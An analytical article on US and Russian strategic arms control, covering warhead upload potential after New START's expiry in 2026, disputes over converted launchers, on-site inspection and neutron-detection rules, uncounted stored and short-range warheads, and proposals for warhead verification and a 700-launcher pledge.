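START II's negotiators relaxed START I's downloading rules to get land-based missiles down to one warhead each. The treaty lifted the caps of 1,250 and 500 on removed warheads and let Russia cut 105 of its SS-19s from six warheads to one. It also dropped the requirement to replace the warhead platform, which made the ban on multiple warheads cheaper to carry out and easier to reverse.

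Under the ban, Russia would have had to destroy its SS-18s, the missiles the United States feared most. The United States would have had to give up its 50 Peacekeepers but could have kept 500 Minuteman IIIs, each with two empty places. If it had also kept the removed warheads and the platforms, it could have put 1,000 warheads back. Russia declared the treaty void in 2002, after the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty.

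### New START: any load, at any time

New START dropped the ban and the cap on downloading, and it let each government distribute its 1,550 warheads among its missiles as it liked. Kristensen, in *US Drops Below New START Warhead Limit For The First Time*, called it a deficiency that the treaty did not limit the stored warheads a side could load back onto its missiles, or the number of missiles that could carry multiple warheads.

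The treaty had one safeguard against a rapid build-up. Its limit of 800 included empty silos, so a state could not keep hundreds of spare ones ready for new missiles. But an empty warhead place on a missile did not count towards any limit.

The United States decided to put only one warhead on each Minuteman III, although New START did not require it. In June 2014, crews at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana removed the extra warheads from the last missile that carried several. An attacker that aims two warheads at a silo can now destroy only one warhead there, where it could once have destroyed three. Russia, which had fewer launchers, instead gave priority to new land-based missiles with several warheads.

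The Air Force also removed missiles from 50 silos, but Congress required it to keep the silos "warm", meaning ready to take missiles again. The empty silos counted toward the limit of 800 but not toward the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

### How many warheads could each side add?

The table gives the estimates in *The Aftermath*, which the Federation of American Scientists published when New START expired in February 2026. The times combine judgements from *The Aftermath* with those of Kristensen and colleagues.

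| Force | United States could add | Russia could add | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | Up to 800 weapons available | Hundreds | Hours to weeks |
| Submarine missiles | 800 to 900 at full load, more realistically 400 to 500 | 200 to 300 | Months |
| Land-based missiles | About 400 | About 400 | Up to several years |

The estimate for American land-based missiles assumes that about half of the 400 deployed Minuteman IIIs could go from one warhead to three, because only those have the right kind of re-entry vehicle. That gives 200 × 3 + 200 × 1, or 800 warheads, twice the present number. The 50 warm silos would add at least 50 more, which the estimate's maximum of 800 seems to leave out. The War Zone's *What The Sunset Of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* reports that some of the missiles would also need a different bus to release several warheads.

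The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives a maximum of 240 deployed submarine launchers with around 1,000 warheads, assuming two of the 14 submarines are in overhaul. Loading eight warheads on each of the 240 missiles would bring the total to 1,920, or about 920 more. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that the Navy would want this, because a submarine whose missiles all carried eight warheads could not fire only a few warheads at a single target. The submarines would also have to come into port in turn to load the extra warheads.

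The bomber estimates vary more. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Expiration of US-Russia Agreement Could Trigger Rapid, Dangerous Nuclear Arms Race* estimates an increase of 480 weapons within weeks, while the Federation of American Scientists says up to 800 are available. The lower figure probably excludes weapons already stored at the bomber bases, which the higher one includes.

Together these assumptions give a theoretical American maximum:

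- 400 land-based missiles: 800 warheads
- 240 submarine missiles × 8 = 1,920 warheads
- Bombers: 800 weapons
- 3,520 in all

*Life after New START* (2026), a post on a website about Russian nuclear forces, also gives a figure of about 3,500 and presents it as a rise from New START's 1,550. But the two numbers follow different counting rules. New START counts each bomber as one warhead, so under its rules the fully loaded force would come to about 2,780 (800 + 1,920 + 60 bombers), which is about 80 per cent above 1,550 rather than more than double it. Reaching the maximum would also take nearly the whole stockpile of 3,700, some of which is meant for shorter-range aircraft, so the United States would have almost no hedge left.

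Russia's potential is smaller. Kristensen and colleagues, citing a 2023 calculation, write that Russia could raise its deployed arsenal by up to 60 per cent. By their own 2026 figures, loading all 810 stored long-range warheads would raise the deployed total by only 45 per cent, from 1,796 to 2,606. On these numbers, Russia has at least about as many empty places as stored warheads, so its upload potential depends mainly on the size of its reserve.

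These are all outside estimates, and neither government publishes how many warheads it could add. An earlier Federation of American Scientists study, *If Arms Control Collapses, US and Russian Strategic Nuclear Arsenals Could Double*, warned that its numbers were projections based on estimates, not predictions.

### Launchers the United States said it had converted

A state could also take a launcher or bomber out of New START's count by converting it so that it could no longer fire a long-range missile or carry nuclear weapons. The United States converted 56 submarine launchers, four on each of its 14 submarines, and 41 B-52 bombers. The submarines and most of the aircraft stayed in service.

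According to The War Zone, the Navy sealed the submarine tubes and removed some internal components. On the bombers, by Russia's account, the Air Force removed the switch that enables nuclear weapons and its connection box, fitted a plate to block the switch, removed cable connectors and capped bundles of wire. None of these changes would be visible by satellite. B-52s that can still carry nuclear weapons have distinguishing antennas on the sides of the rear fuselage, but Russia was asking about the equipment inside the converted bombers.

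Russia objected that the changes did not go far enough and that it could not regularly check whether the United States had undone them. It therefore still regarded the 97 launchers and bombers as part of the American force. The United States had 280 submarine launchers, 450 missile silos and about 60 nuclear-capable bombers, or about 790 in all. Adding the 97 would have brought the total to about 890, over the limit of 800.

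The United States replied that its conversions met the treaty's requirements, and the text gave this claim some support. The Congressional Research Service describes New START's rules on conversion and elimination as far less demanding than START I's. The negotiators had deliberately given each side more freedom to choose its methods, and the United States used that freedom.

The United States held that a converted tube could not fire a missile in its present state, while Russia was concerned about how long it would take to make the tube work again. Anatoly Antonov, the Russian ambassador in Washington, said in March 2019 that Moscow would not discuss extending the treaty until the United States had dealt with the complaint. Russia agreed to the extension in 2021 with the dispute still unresolved.

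US actions since then support Russia's point that the conversions were reversible, though they do not show that the conversions broke the treaty. In December 2024 Congress authorised the Air Force to restore nuclear equipment to the B-52s once New START ended. A law of July 2025 provided $62 million for work on reopening the submarine tubes after 1 March 2026, or about $1.1 million a tube if it covers all 56. The Federation of American Scientists expects the work to take several months or even years and to meet opposition inside the government, but a new submarine would cost far more and take much longer. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, thought the changes fairly easy to undo, saying the Navy had not "poured concrete in the tubes" (Lewis and Stein 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, podcast episode).

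If the 48 tubes on the 12 submarines normally available held missiles carrying the current average of four or five warheads each, they would add about 190 to 240 warheads. The Navy would also need the missiles to fill those tubes.

### Since February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to its main limits for another year, without inspections. American and Russian negotiators reportedly reached an informal understanding in Abu Dhabi to observe the limits for six months, but the White House press secretary said she knew of no such agreement. The State Department then rejected Putin's offer. CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires* reported that Russia's foreign ministry said neither side was bound any longer. But Kristensen and colleagues wrote in May that Moscow had indicated it would stay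 within the limits.

American officials quickly described the stored warheads as an option. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament forum in Geneva that the treaty had imposed "unilateral constraints". According to TRT World, U.S. options included activating nuclear capabilities that the country was not deploying. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *США готовы установить дополнительные ядерные боеголовки на ракеты Minuteman III* that the Air Force command in charge of Minuteman missiles and bombers said it was ready, if ordered, to load more warheads on the missiles and return every B-52 to nuclear duty.

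On 10 February, Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) went further and reported that the Navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines. This is doubtful, because the Navy would have had to reopen tubes within five days of the treaty's end, and the money for that work was not available until March. Later accounts do not support the report either. *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (Howard, 2026), by a serving naval officer in the October issue of a naval journal, still gives 20 working tubes on each submarine.

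*Nuclear Weapons Issues & The Accelerating Arms Race* (2026), a newsletter from the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, reports that the Air Force flew a Minuteman III with two warheads from California on 3 March, and presents the test as a sign that the United States is returning to multiple warheads on land-based missiles. The test is weak evidence of that, because the Air Force also flew Minuteman IIIs with several unarmed re-entry vehicles while New START was in force, but it does show that the missile can still carry more than one warhead.

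*DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reports that by September, Congress had funded reopening the submarine tubes and ordered the Pentagon to plan for adding warheads to the Minuteman III. Senior Pentagon officials who previewed a review of nuclear forces in August did not directly address whether the deployed long-range force would grow. Neither government appears to have announced adding a warhead to a deployed missile.

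Russia's actual load is uncertain for a different reason. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russian missiles carried about 1,596 warheads in March 2026, slightly above 1,550 even before counting bombers, but they judge that Russia appears to have stayed below the limits. An estimate made from satellite photographs and public statements isn't precise enough to settle a difference of 3 per cent. The State Department had a similar difficulty with 2024, concluding that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for part of the year.

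### The hedge as insurance and as a threat

The hedge is meant to cover two risks. If engineers found a fault in one type of warhead, the United States would need enough spares of another type to replace it, but its total would not have to rise above the old limit. If Russia or China built up its forces, the United States would need to deploy more warheads than before. The reserve also made reductions easier to accept, since a government takes less of a risk in removing warheads it can restore.

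Russia cannot tell which risk a stored American warhead is meant to cover. Russian planners have to consider that the United States could add more warheads than Russia could, and American planners have to consider a Russian increase of several hundred. The Federation of American Scientists expects both countries to rely more on worst-case assumptions now that they no longer exchange data. Reopening the tubes would be legal and might be only a precaution, but Russia would see it as confirming the complaint it had made for years.

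Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators on New START, argued before a Senate committee in February that keeping the limits for another year would spare the United States a rapid Russian upload while it prepared for China's growing force. The estimates only partly support her argument, because Russia's largest gain on missiles would be on land, where uploading is slowest. Charles Richard, a former head of the American nuclear command, opposed an extension without verification. In testimony quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US-Russia nuclear treaty to expire as attention turns to China's expanding arsenal*, he said such a limit "does not constrain Russia to the same way that it constrains us". On the numbers alone, this is hard to accept, since the United States has the larger reserve and more empty warhead places on its submarine missiles. His argument is stronger on verification,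 because an unverified limit binds a government more tightly if it expects its legislature and press to expose any breach.

How much a hedge alarms the other side probably depends on how quickly its owner could load it and whether anyone would notice. Loading warheads onto missiles in hundreds of silos would take years and involve convoys and crews that satellites can photograph. Bombers can be armed faster, but governments have a reason not to keep weapons aboard them, since the weapons would be exposed to accidents and terrorist attacks. Submarines are the hardest case because their missiles could take hundreds of extra warheads within months, during ordinary visits to port, and satellite images would show the same submarine leaving with the same number of tubes.

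## Counting the warheads actually on missiles: New START

By the 2000s, START I's attributed totals were far from the number of warheads missiles actually carried. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010) points out that the last START data exchange, in July 2009, showed the United States with more than 5,900 deployed warheads, while the Pentagon put the number below 2,200. Part of the gap came from empty launchers. START counted 50 empty Peacekeeper silos at ten warheads each, which added 500. It also counted 96 tubes on four converted Navy submarines that could no longer hold ballistic missiles, according to *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010), from the State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation.

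The Pentagon's lower figure followed the Moscow Treaty of 2002, under which each government decided for itself what to count.

### Two honest totals

Under the Moscow Treaty, the United States counted weapons stored at bomber bases and Russia did not. Kristensen's 2010 estimates show how large the difference was. The Russian-method column gives his totals under New START's rules, minus the one warhead those rules count for each bomber.

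| Force in 2010 | Total by the American method | Total by the Russian method |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About 2,100 | About 1,590 |
| Russia | About 2,600 | About 1,660 |

The treaty's limit was a range of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads. Russia could have claimed that its force was already below 1,700, while an American official using the Pentagon's method could have counted the same force as 400 above the top of the range. Neither country would have been in breach, because the limit applied only on 31 December 2012. The Congressional Research Service notes that the treaty was due to expire that same day. A government could therefore have met the limit and put its warheads back the next day.

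The Moscow Treaty also had no means of verification. Each side relied on START's inspections and data until START expired on 5 December 2009, and then had neither until New START took effect fourteen months later. The actual warhead totals were classified. Ford pointed out that if one side had already reduced to 1,700 warheads, New START's limit of 1,550 would require it to remove only 150 more, less than nine per cent.

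### Three limits and a list

New START gave both governments the same rules. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev had planned two limits, one on delivery vehicles and one on warheads. Negotiators later added a third, on deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers.

When an American submarine goes in for a long overhaul, the Navy takes out its missiles. The missiles then no longer count toward the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and their warheads no longer count toward the limit of 1,550. The empty tubes still count toward the limit of 800. START would have counted the tubes as full. As a result, according to the bureau, some submarine missiles in a storage bunker counted as deployed while others beside them did not.

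New START counts the re-entry vehicles on each deployed missile, so each government had to know and declare the number for every one. The American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that "warhead" in the treaty is only a unit of account, so an unloaded bomber can count as one warhead.

The declarations are based on a shared database that lists every missile and bomber. Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, the owner marks each one with a permanent, unique identifier. The mark goes on the missile's first stage, with copies on its container and on or near its launcher. The owner must notify the other side within five days of putting a missile into a silo or taking one out. It must also give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile leaves the factory, so that the other side can watch by satellite. The two governments exchanged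 more than 25,000 notifications over the treaty's life, Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists told NPR in *For the first time in decades* (2026).

Identifiers help inspectors detect hidden missiles. If the database lists ten missiles in storage and an inspector counts ten, the inspector still can't tell whether they are the listed ones without checking identifiers. A single missile whose identifier is missing from the database is evidence of cheating.

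### One missile under covers

Each side could make ten inspections a year at bases for missiles, submarines and bombers. At a base with silos, an inspection went like this:

1. A team of up to ten inspectors lands at an agreed airport and names the base it wants to see, within four hours of arriving. An hour after that, the host may no longer remove missiles from the base, open silo doors or start work on re-entry vehicles there.
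2. The host takes the team to the base within 24 hours and tells it in writing how many re-entry vehicles each deployed missile there carries.
3. The team then picks one missile. At the silo, inspectors check the coordinates with a satellite receiver to make sure that the host has brought them to the right one.
4. They watch the door open from no more than 50 metres away. From then on they may keep the silo's edge in sight, along with any vehicle that takes away the missile's front section, so that nobody can remove a re-entry vehicle unseen.
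5. The host may cover the re-entry vehicles, but the covers must not hide how many there are. Inspectors may measure hard covers beforehand.
6. Each inspector gets up to 15 minutes, from no more than five metres away, to count the covered shapes.

Afterwards the inspectors may search the room where the host prepared the front section, in case someone left a re-entry vehicle there.

A missile may also carry decoys or ballast, which don't count. If the host says that an object on the front section is not nuclear, it must satisfy the inspectors, and it may use a neutron detector because the plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons. Two readings taken well away from the missile are averaged to give the background. The object passes if its reading is no higher than that average plus four times its square root, so the limit is 140 counts for a background of 100 and 480 for a background of 400.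 Neutron counts vary at random by roughly their square root, so a harmless object would rarely fail by chance. A higher background widens the margin, and a weak source could then go undetected, which is probably why the host must find another spot if the background averages more than 450.

### Why one missile is enough

The host declares how many warheads are on each missile at the base before it learns which missile the inspectors want to check, and it can't change the numbers afterward. A government that under-declares some of its missiles is therefore betting that the inspectors will choose one of the others.

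Suppose Russia, with about 470 deployed missiles, secretly put one extra warhead on each of 100 of them, and that eight of the ten American inspections in a year each checked one deployed missile chosen at random. Each inspection would have about a 79 per cent chance of missing the overloaded missiles, and the chance that all eight would miss them is about 15 per cent (0.79 to the eighth power). Russia would therefore run about an 85 per cent risk of being caught within a year to gain 100 warheads.

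A cheating state could lower its risk of exposure by concentrating 100 extra warheads on 20 missiles, five on each. The chance of exposure would then be about 29 per cent in the first year and 82 per cent over five years. These figures are slightly too high, because inspectors choose a base before they choose a missile, and the state could put all its overloaded missiles at a base they seldom visit. But 100 warheads is about six per cent of the limit, which would hardly be worth a risk of that size.

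Under START I, inspectors checked only whether a missile carried more re-entry vehicles than the number attributed to it. If they found two on a missile that counted as carrying three, the total didn't change. Under New START, the number they found had to match the number declared. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, this made New START the first treaty to verify actual warhead numbers.

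Critics thought the new system was too thin. START had twelve kinds of inspections and exhibitions, and the Heritage Foundation's *New START* argues that only two of the older treaty's verification provisions survived largely intact. Short-notice inspections fell from 28 a year to 18, of which eight were for sites and weapons that were not deployed. But one visit to a missile base now covered what had taken two under START. The number of Russian sites had also halved, from about 70 to 35, so 18 visits could cover a larger share of them than 28 had.

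New START's critics were right that the treaty weakened monitoring at Votkinsk, where Russia builds its mobile missiles. American monitors had watched the factory continuously under START, and the 48-hour notice was a weaker substitute. The critics' case on telemetry is less strong, because START needed flight-test data partly to set the number of warheads attributed to each missile type, and New START no longer used attributed numbers for missiles.

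### Conventional warheads count too

In 2010 the Pentagon was considering putting conventional warheads on a few long-range missiles. New START counts a conventionally armed re-entry vehicle as one warhead, the same as a nuclear one.

A neutron detector might have confirmed that a re-entry vehicle was conventional on the day of an inspection, but the owner could have replaced it with a nuclear one the following week, and the missile would have looked the same from outside the silo. Exempting conventional warheads would have given states an incentive to declare missiles conventional. Counting both kinds removed that incentive, and the United States gave up little by agreeing to it. James Miller, a Pentagon official, told senators that conventionally armed missiles would be only a "niche capability", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ballistic, Yes, Non-Ballistic, No*.

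Miller also said the United States would not count gliding weapons that were not associated with either kind of ballistic missile. Russia later accepted that its Avangard glider did count, since an ICBM carries it. Whether a glider counted toward the limit therefore depended on what launched it.

### The American total in 2022

The two governments last exchanged totals for 1 September 2022, when the United States declared 1,420 deployed warheads on 659 missiles and bombers. The treaty let each government publish such totals but kept the identifiers and site coordinates secret. An outsider can work out the average load of an American submarine missile because each bomber counts as one warhead and each land-based missile carries one.

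- 1,420 − 43 for bombers = 1,377 warheads on missiles
- 1,377 − 396 for land-based missiles = 981 on submarine missiles
- 981 ÷ 220 submarine missiles = about 4.5 each

Kristensen and colleagues estimate that American missiles carried about 1,370 warheads in February 2026, which is close to this. Topwar's *Ядерный арсенал США, 2026 год* summarises their estimate in Russian. Under START I's rule of eight warheads per missile, the same 220 submarine missiles would have counted as 1,760 warheads, 779 more than they carried.

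The average does not show how many warheads a given missile carries. Some may carry one or two, for a small strike, and others the full eight. Russian inspectors at an American submarine base would have been told the number for each missile.

### How the checks ended

Both governments stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to let them resume in August 2022, during its war in Ukraine. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, and Russia stopped supplying data and notifications. The United States then withheld its own. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The two countries had already used its one permitted extension, of five years, in 2021.

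Inspectors counted re-entry vehicles for only about nine of the treaty's fifteen years. For the next three years each side had the other's declarations but could not check them, and after that it had no declarations either. According to CBS News, the State Department judged in January 2026 that Russia had not significantly exceeded the limits, but by then the United States could not rule out a small breach.

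### A limit of 700 without inspectors

Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Two days later, in *The 700 Club*, Jeffrey Lewis (2026) suggested they discuss a statement from each president that his country will stay at or below 700 deployed ICBMs, submarine missiles and heavy bombers as long as the other two do.

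Lewis chose delivery vehicles because the three countries are much closer in them than in warheads. He puts the American stockpile at 3,748 warheads in 2023, the Russian at about 4,600 and the Chinese at more than 600. In February China's foreign ministry had refused to join disarmament talks because its forces were "not at all on the same scale". His table of deployed forces looks very different:

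| Country | ICBMs | Submarine missiles | Heavy bombers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, September 2022 | 396 | 220 | 43 | 659 |
| Russia, September 2022 | 310 | About 160 | Up to 70 | 540 |
| China, 2025 | 400 | Up to 72 | About 20 | About 492 |
| China, if every launcher held a missile | 550 | Up to 72 | About 20 | About 642 |

The American and Russian totals are those the two countries declared, and the Chinese ICBM figures come from the Pentagon. The Chinese submarine and bomber numbers are Lewis's estimates, based on six submarines with up to 12 missiles each and one brigade of aircraft.

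All three countries are below 700, so none would have to destroy anything, and no inspectors would be needed to confirm destruction. Lewis argues that satellites can count missiles and bombers well enough, and that the only paperwork would be a national statement of which systems the limit covers. He cites a precedent from late 2009, when the White House proposed a political pledge not to build beyond START's limits after the treaty expired. Moscow refused, partly because only a ratified treaty could admit foreign inspectors. That objection would not apply to a pledge without inspections.

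Lewis admits that the rules fit China awkwardly, particularly its empty silos. The last two rows of the table differ by about 150 Chinese launchers, and a satellite cannot tell a loaded silo from an empty one. New START would not have counted the empty ones toward its limit of 700. For now the difference doesn't matter, because China would be 58 launchers under the limit even if every silo were full. But China is still building silos and submarines, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026). Five more submarines with 12 missiles each would raise the highest possible count to 702, and whether China was within the limit would then depend on how many of its silos were loaded.

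The United States has about 790 launchers and nuclear bombers if empty silos and submarines under repair are included, so it could not agree to the stricter rule of counting every launcher without making cuts. It has little room even under the looser count. The 220 missiles it had at sea in 2022 would fill eleven submarines, and reopening four tubes on each could add 44 more, bringing the total under that count to 703. A pledge based on the looser count would require no US cuts today, but it would conflict with work that Congress has already funded.

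China's H-6N bomber is also hard to classify. It descends from a Soviet medium bomber of the 1950s, so negotiators would have to decide whether it counts as a heavy bomber, as they did with the Soviet Backfire in the 1970s. China has only about 20 of them, so the decision would hardly change the total.

Lewis's larger caveat is that the pledge would not limit warheads. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) warned that about 300 new Chinese silos, with ten warheads on each missile, would hold more warheads than the entire deployed American strategic force. China doesn't have 3,000 warheads for them, and its present stockpile is about one per delivery vehicle. But Lewis says China is on pace to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. If every launcher held a missile, China would need only a little over two warheads per delivery vehicle to match the 1,420 the United States declared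 in 2022.

The Interim Agreement left this gap open in 1972, and Lewis does not claim to close it. He expects the United States to answer China's growth first by putting more warheads on its existing missiles and later by building more missiles and bombers, with Russia following. The pledge would block only the later step. Lewis defends it as a way to allow time for talks, arguing that such increases are hard to stop once governments have planned them. That is a fair argument for a pledge made soon, but once China has more than 700 launchers, making the pledge would require it to give some up or ask the others to trust that some of its silos are empty.

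## Deciding what to leave uncounted: stored and short-range warheads

Lewis's pledge would leave every warhead uncounted, and even New START counted fewer than two in five American and Russian warheads. Obama and Medvedev agreed in London in April 2009 that the new treaty would cover "strategic offensive arms". According to the Congressional Research Service, this meant that it would not deal with stored warheads or nonstrategic weapons. Nonstrategic weapons, also called tactical or theatre weapons, are mainly shorter-range missiles and bombs for fighter aircraft. No treaty has limited the number of warheads for these weapons, or either country's total stock of warheads.

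### What the 1,550 limit missed

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a table they have since updated, give these estimates for 2026:

| Warheads | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range, on missiles or at bomber bases | 1,796 | 1,670 |
| Short-range, at air bases in Europe | 0 | 100 |
| In storage | 2,604 | 1,930 |
| Military stockpile | 4,400 | 3,700 |
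| Retired, awaiting dismantling | 1,020 | 1,342 |

About 1,794 of Russia's stored warheads are for short-range weapons.

DiNanno (2026), in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, complained that New START covered almost all deployed American nuclear forces but "only a fraction of Russia's much larger stockpile". He was comparing America's deployed weapons with Russia's whole stockpile. In September 2022 the treaty counted 1,549 Russian warheads and 1,420 American ones, or about 35 and 38 per cent of the stockpiles in the table. The two countries differ mainly in the kinds of warheads the treaty left out. More than three-fifths of Russia's are for short-range weapons, while most of the American ones are spares that could go back on long-range missiles and bombers.

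The Russian figures are also uncertain. In March 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, told Congress that Russia had about 4,600 warheads, of which 2,600 were for long-range forces and "up to 2,000" for theatre weapons. Kristensen and colleagues write that the American government had not published such an estimate for more than three decades. They could already account for the 2,600, so they raised their estimate of short-range warheads by about a fifth, largely because of Correll's total. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026) still cites their earlier figure of 1,477. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, think the true stockpile is nearer 4,400 than 4,600.

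### Why launchers are a poor proxy here

Counting launchers worked for the SS-18 because it had only a nuclear role. The Iskander, a short-range Russian missile launched from a truck, can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and Russia has fired conventionally armed Iskanders at Ukraine throughout the war. Nearly every Russian launcher for short-range nuclear weapons has both roles. If a treaty counted each of 100 such launchers as one nuclear warhead, the total would be 100 whether Russia had 100 nuclear warheads for them or none. To meet a lower limit, Russia would also have to give up conventional firepower.

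The alternative is to count the warheads themselves, but *Everything Counts* (Pomper, Alberque and colleagues, 2022) lists obstacles to this. Warheads are small and easy to move, and their designs are among a nuclear state's most closely held secrets. Even defining a warhead is difficult, because technicians regularly replace its parts and configurations vary widely. A state could remove a part and claim that what remained was not a warhead.

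Drafters would also have to define "nonstrategic". The Congressional Research Service's *Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons* considers several tests, and each has exceptions. A test based on range would misclassify some early Soviet submarine missiles, which flew only about 500 miles but could hit American cities from close offshore. A test based on explosive power would misclassify the low-yield warhead that the United States has put on a submarine missile counted under New START. The simplest test treats every weapon outside the strategic treaties as nonstrategic, but that would include the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that Russia says flew 14,000 km in a test in October 2025.

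Even with good definitions, neither side has been eager to give up its short-range weapons. Russia regards its own as an offset to NATO's stronger conventional forces. It has refused to discuss limits until the United States removes its bombs from Europe, but Pomper and colleagues found that NATO allies want them to stay. Inspecting those bombs would also mean admitting Russian inspectors to bases in allied countries.

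### Banning a whole class of missile

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty avoided counting warheads by eliminating the missiles that carried them. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692. Each country could remove and keep the warheads first, so the treaty did not require either to destroy any.

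A ban is easier to check than a ceiling because finding one banned missile proves a violation, as finding a cruise missile at the wrong bomber base would have under START I. A ban also removes the legal factories, spare missiles and training that could hide an illegal force. But it can be hard to tell whether a missile belongs to the banned class. The INF Treaty banned the SS-20 but allowed the similar SS-25, so inspectors at former SS-20 bases could use neutron detectors to tell the SS-20's three warheads from the SS-25's one.

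Baker judges that the strongest monitoring systems, including this one, had no known major failure and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. But detection did not save the treaty. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia later acknowledged the missile but put its range at 480 km, just below the treaty's 500 km threshold. According to American intelligence, Russia had flown it well beyond 500 km from a fixed test launcher, then flown the same missile a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. The treaty allowed the longer flights from fixed test launchers for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, so neither test alone would have looked like a violation. The United States withdrew in 2019, and debris found in Ukraine in early 2026 confirmed that Russia had used the 9M729 there.

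### Promises without inspectors

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its land-based short-range nuclear weapons from overseas and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships and submarines. He had not consulted Moscow and did not make the withdrawal conditional on a reply. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, whereas START I had taken nine years to negotiate.

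Under its pledge, the United States dismantled about 2,150 warheads for land-based weapons, including 1,300 artillery shells. The Navy withdrew about 500 more weapons, and NATO then cut the number of American bombs in Europe by about 700. All the withdrawals from overseas bases and ships were complete by mid-1992, but dismantling took most of the decade because only one plant could do it.

Boris Yeltsin later promised that Russia would destroy all its warheads for artillery and short-range missiles, a third of those for naval weapons and half of those for its air force's tactical weapons. Nobody outside Russia could check the fractions, because Moscow had not said how many warheads it started with. Estimates for 1991 range from 15,000 to 21,700.

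DiNanno said in February that Russia had disregarded its commitments and "failed to remove or destroy" its theatre-range systems. He is right that the pledges were not legally binding and that Russia has modernised these forces. But an estimate of 1,794 today implies a cut of almost nine-tenths, even from the lowest figure for 1991. The American government's estimate has fallen from between 2,000 and 4,000 about fifteen years ago to between 1,000 and 2,000. The Congressional Research Service reports that Russia dismantled warheads more slowly than the United States, and that analysts disagree about whether it lacked money, was waiting for old weapons to reach retirement or wanted to keep the option of redeploying them. The pledges produced large cuts quickly, but without a declared starting number neither government could prove whether Russia had kept all its promises.

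### Trying to count warheads

In March 1997 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed in Helsinki on a framework for a third START treaty. It would have limited each side to between 2,000 and 2,500 deployed strategic warheads. For the first time, it would also have included measures to make warhead stocks more transparent and to destroy warheads. The two sides would have discussed short-range weapons separately. But they had agreed to start negotiating only after START II took effect, which it never did.

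The two governments came closest to limiting all warheads in 2020. The Trump administration discussed extending New START for a year if both sides froze their total warheads for the same period, and Russia agreed to include short-range ones. The plan failed because Washington insisted on monitoring and Moscow refused. A freeze is as hard to check as a ceiling, even though it doesn't require anyone to destroy warheads. To verify that a stockpile has not grown from 4,400 warheads to 4,450, a government needs a reliable count of the whole stockpile at the start and another at the end.

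Monitors would also have to confirm that an object presented as a warhead really was one. Measuring its radiation in detail could confirm this but could also reveal how the weapon is built. Scientists have tested several ways to avoid revealing the design.

In July 1989, American scientists placed a gamma-ray detector on a missile tube aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea and identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239 in the warhead inside. A Soviet helicopter carrying a neutron detector picked up the same warhead from tens of metres away. The experiment showed that inspectors could detect a warhead without opening the missile, but only from close range, so they could not search a whole country for hidden warheads this way.

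At Los Alamos in August 2000, American scientists showed Russian officials a system that measured a secret plutonium component in a closed container. A barrier in the electronics withheld the readings and displayed only whether the object passed each test, such as whether it held more than a set mass of plutonium. This protected the design, but a plain lump of the right plutonium could pass some of the tests. A visiting inspector would also have to trust that the host had not rigged the electronics.

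Physicists at Princeton tested another approach in 2016, which compares an object with a warhead known to be genuine. Suppose a genuine warhead lets 640 neutrons through to a detector. The host secretly loads the detector with 360 counts beforehand, so a genuine warhead brings the total to 1,000. A fake that let 700 through would bring it to 1,060. The inspector sees 1,000 whenever the warhead is genuine and learns nothing about its design. To stop the host from adjusting the load to suit a fake, the inspector decides which detectors to use on the known warhead and which on the object under test. The physicists told apart different arrangements of metal cubes but did not test a warhead. The method also needs a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. An inspector could perhaps pick one from a deployed missile, since a state is unlikely to rely on missiles armed with fakes.

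Each of the three tests checks a single object in front of a detector. A limit on total warheads would also require a list of all of them. Pomper and colleagues propose compiling it through an exchange of historical stockpile data protected by cryptography. If the two governments agreed on decades of production and dismantling records, a hidden reserve would have to be consistent with those records too. A state that had kept some warheads out of its records from the start might still escape notice.

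### Tanks beyond the Urals

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe shows how a state can use the gaps in a partial limit. The 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact capped their tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Each alliance could keep up to 20,000 tanks there.

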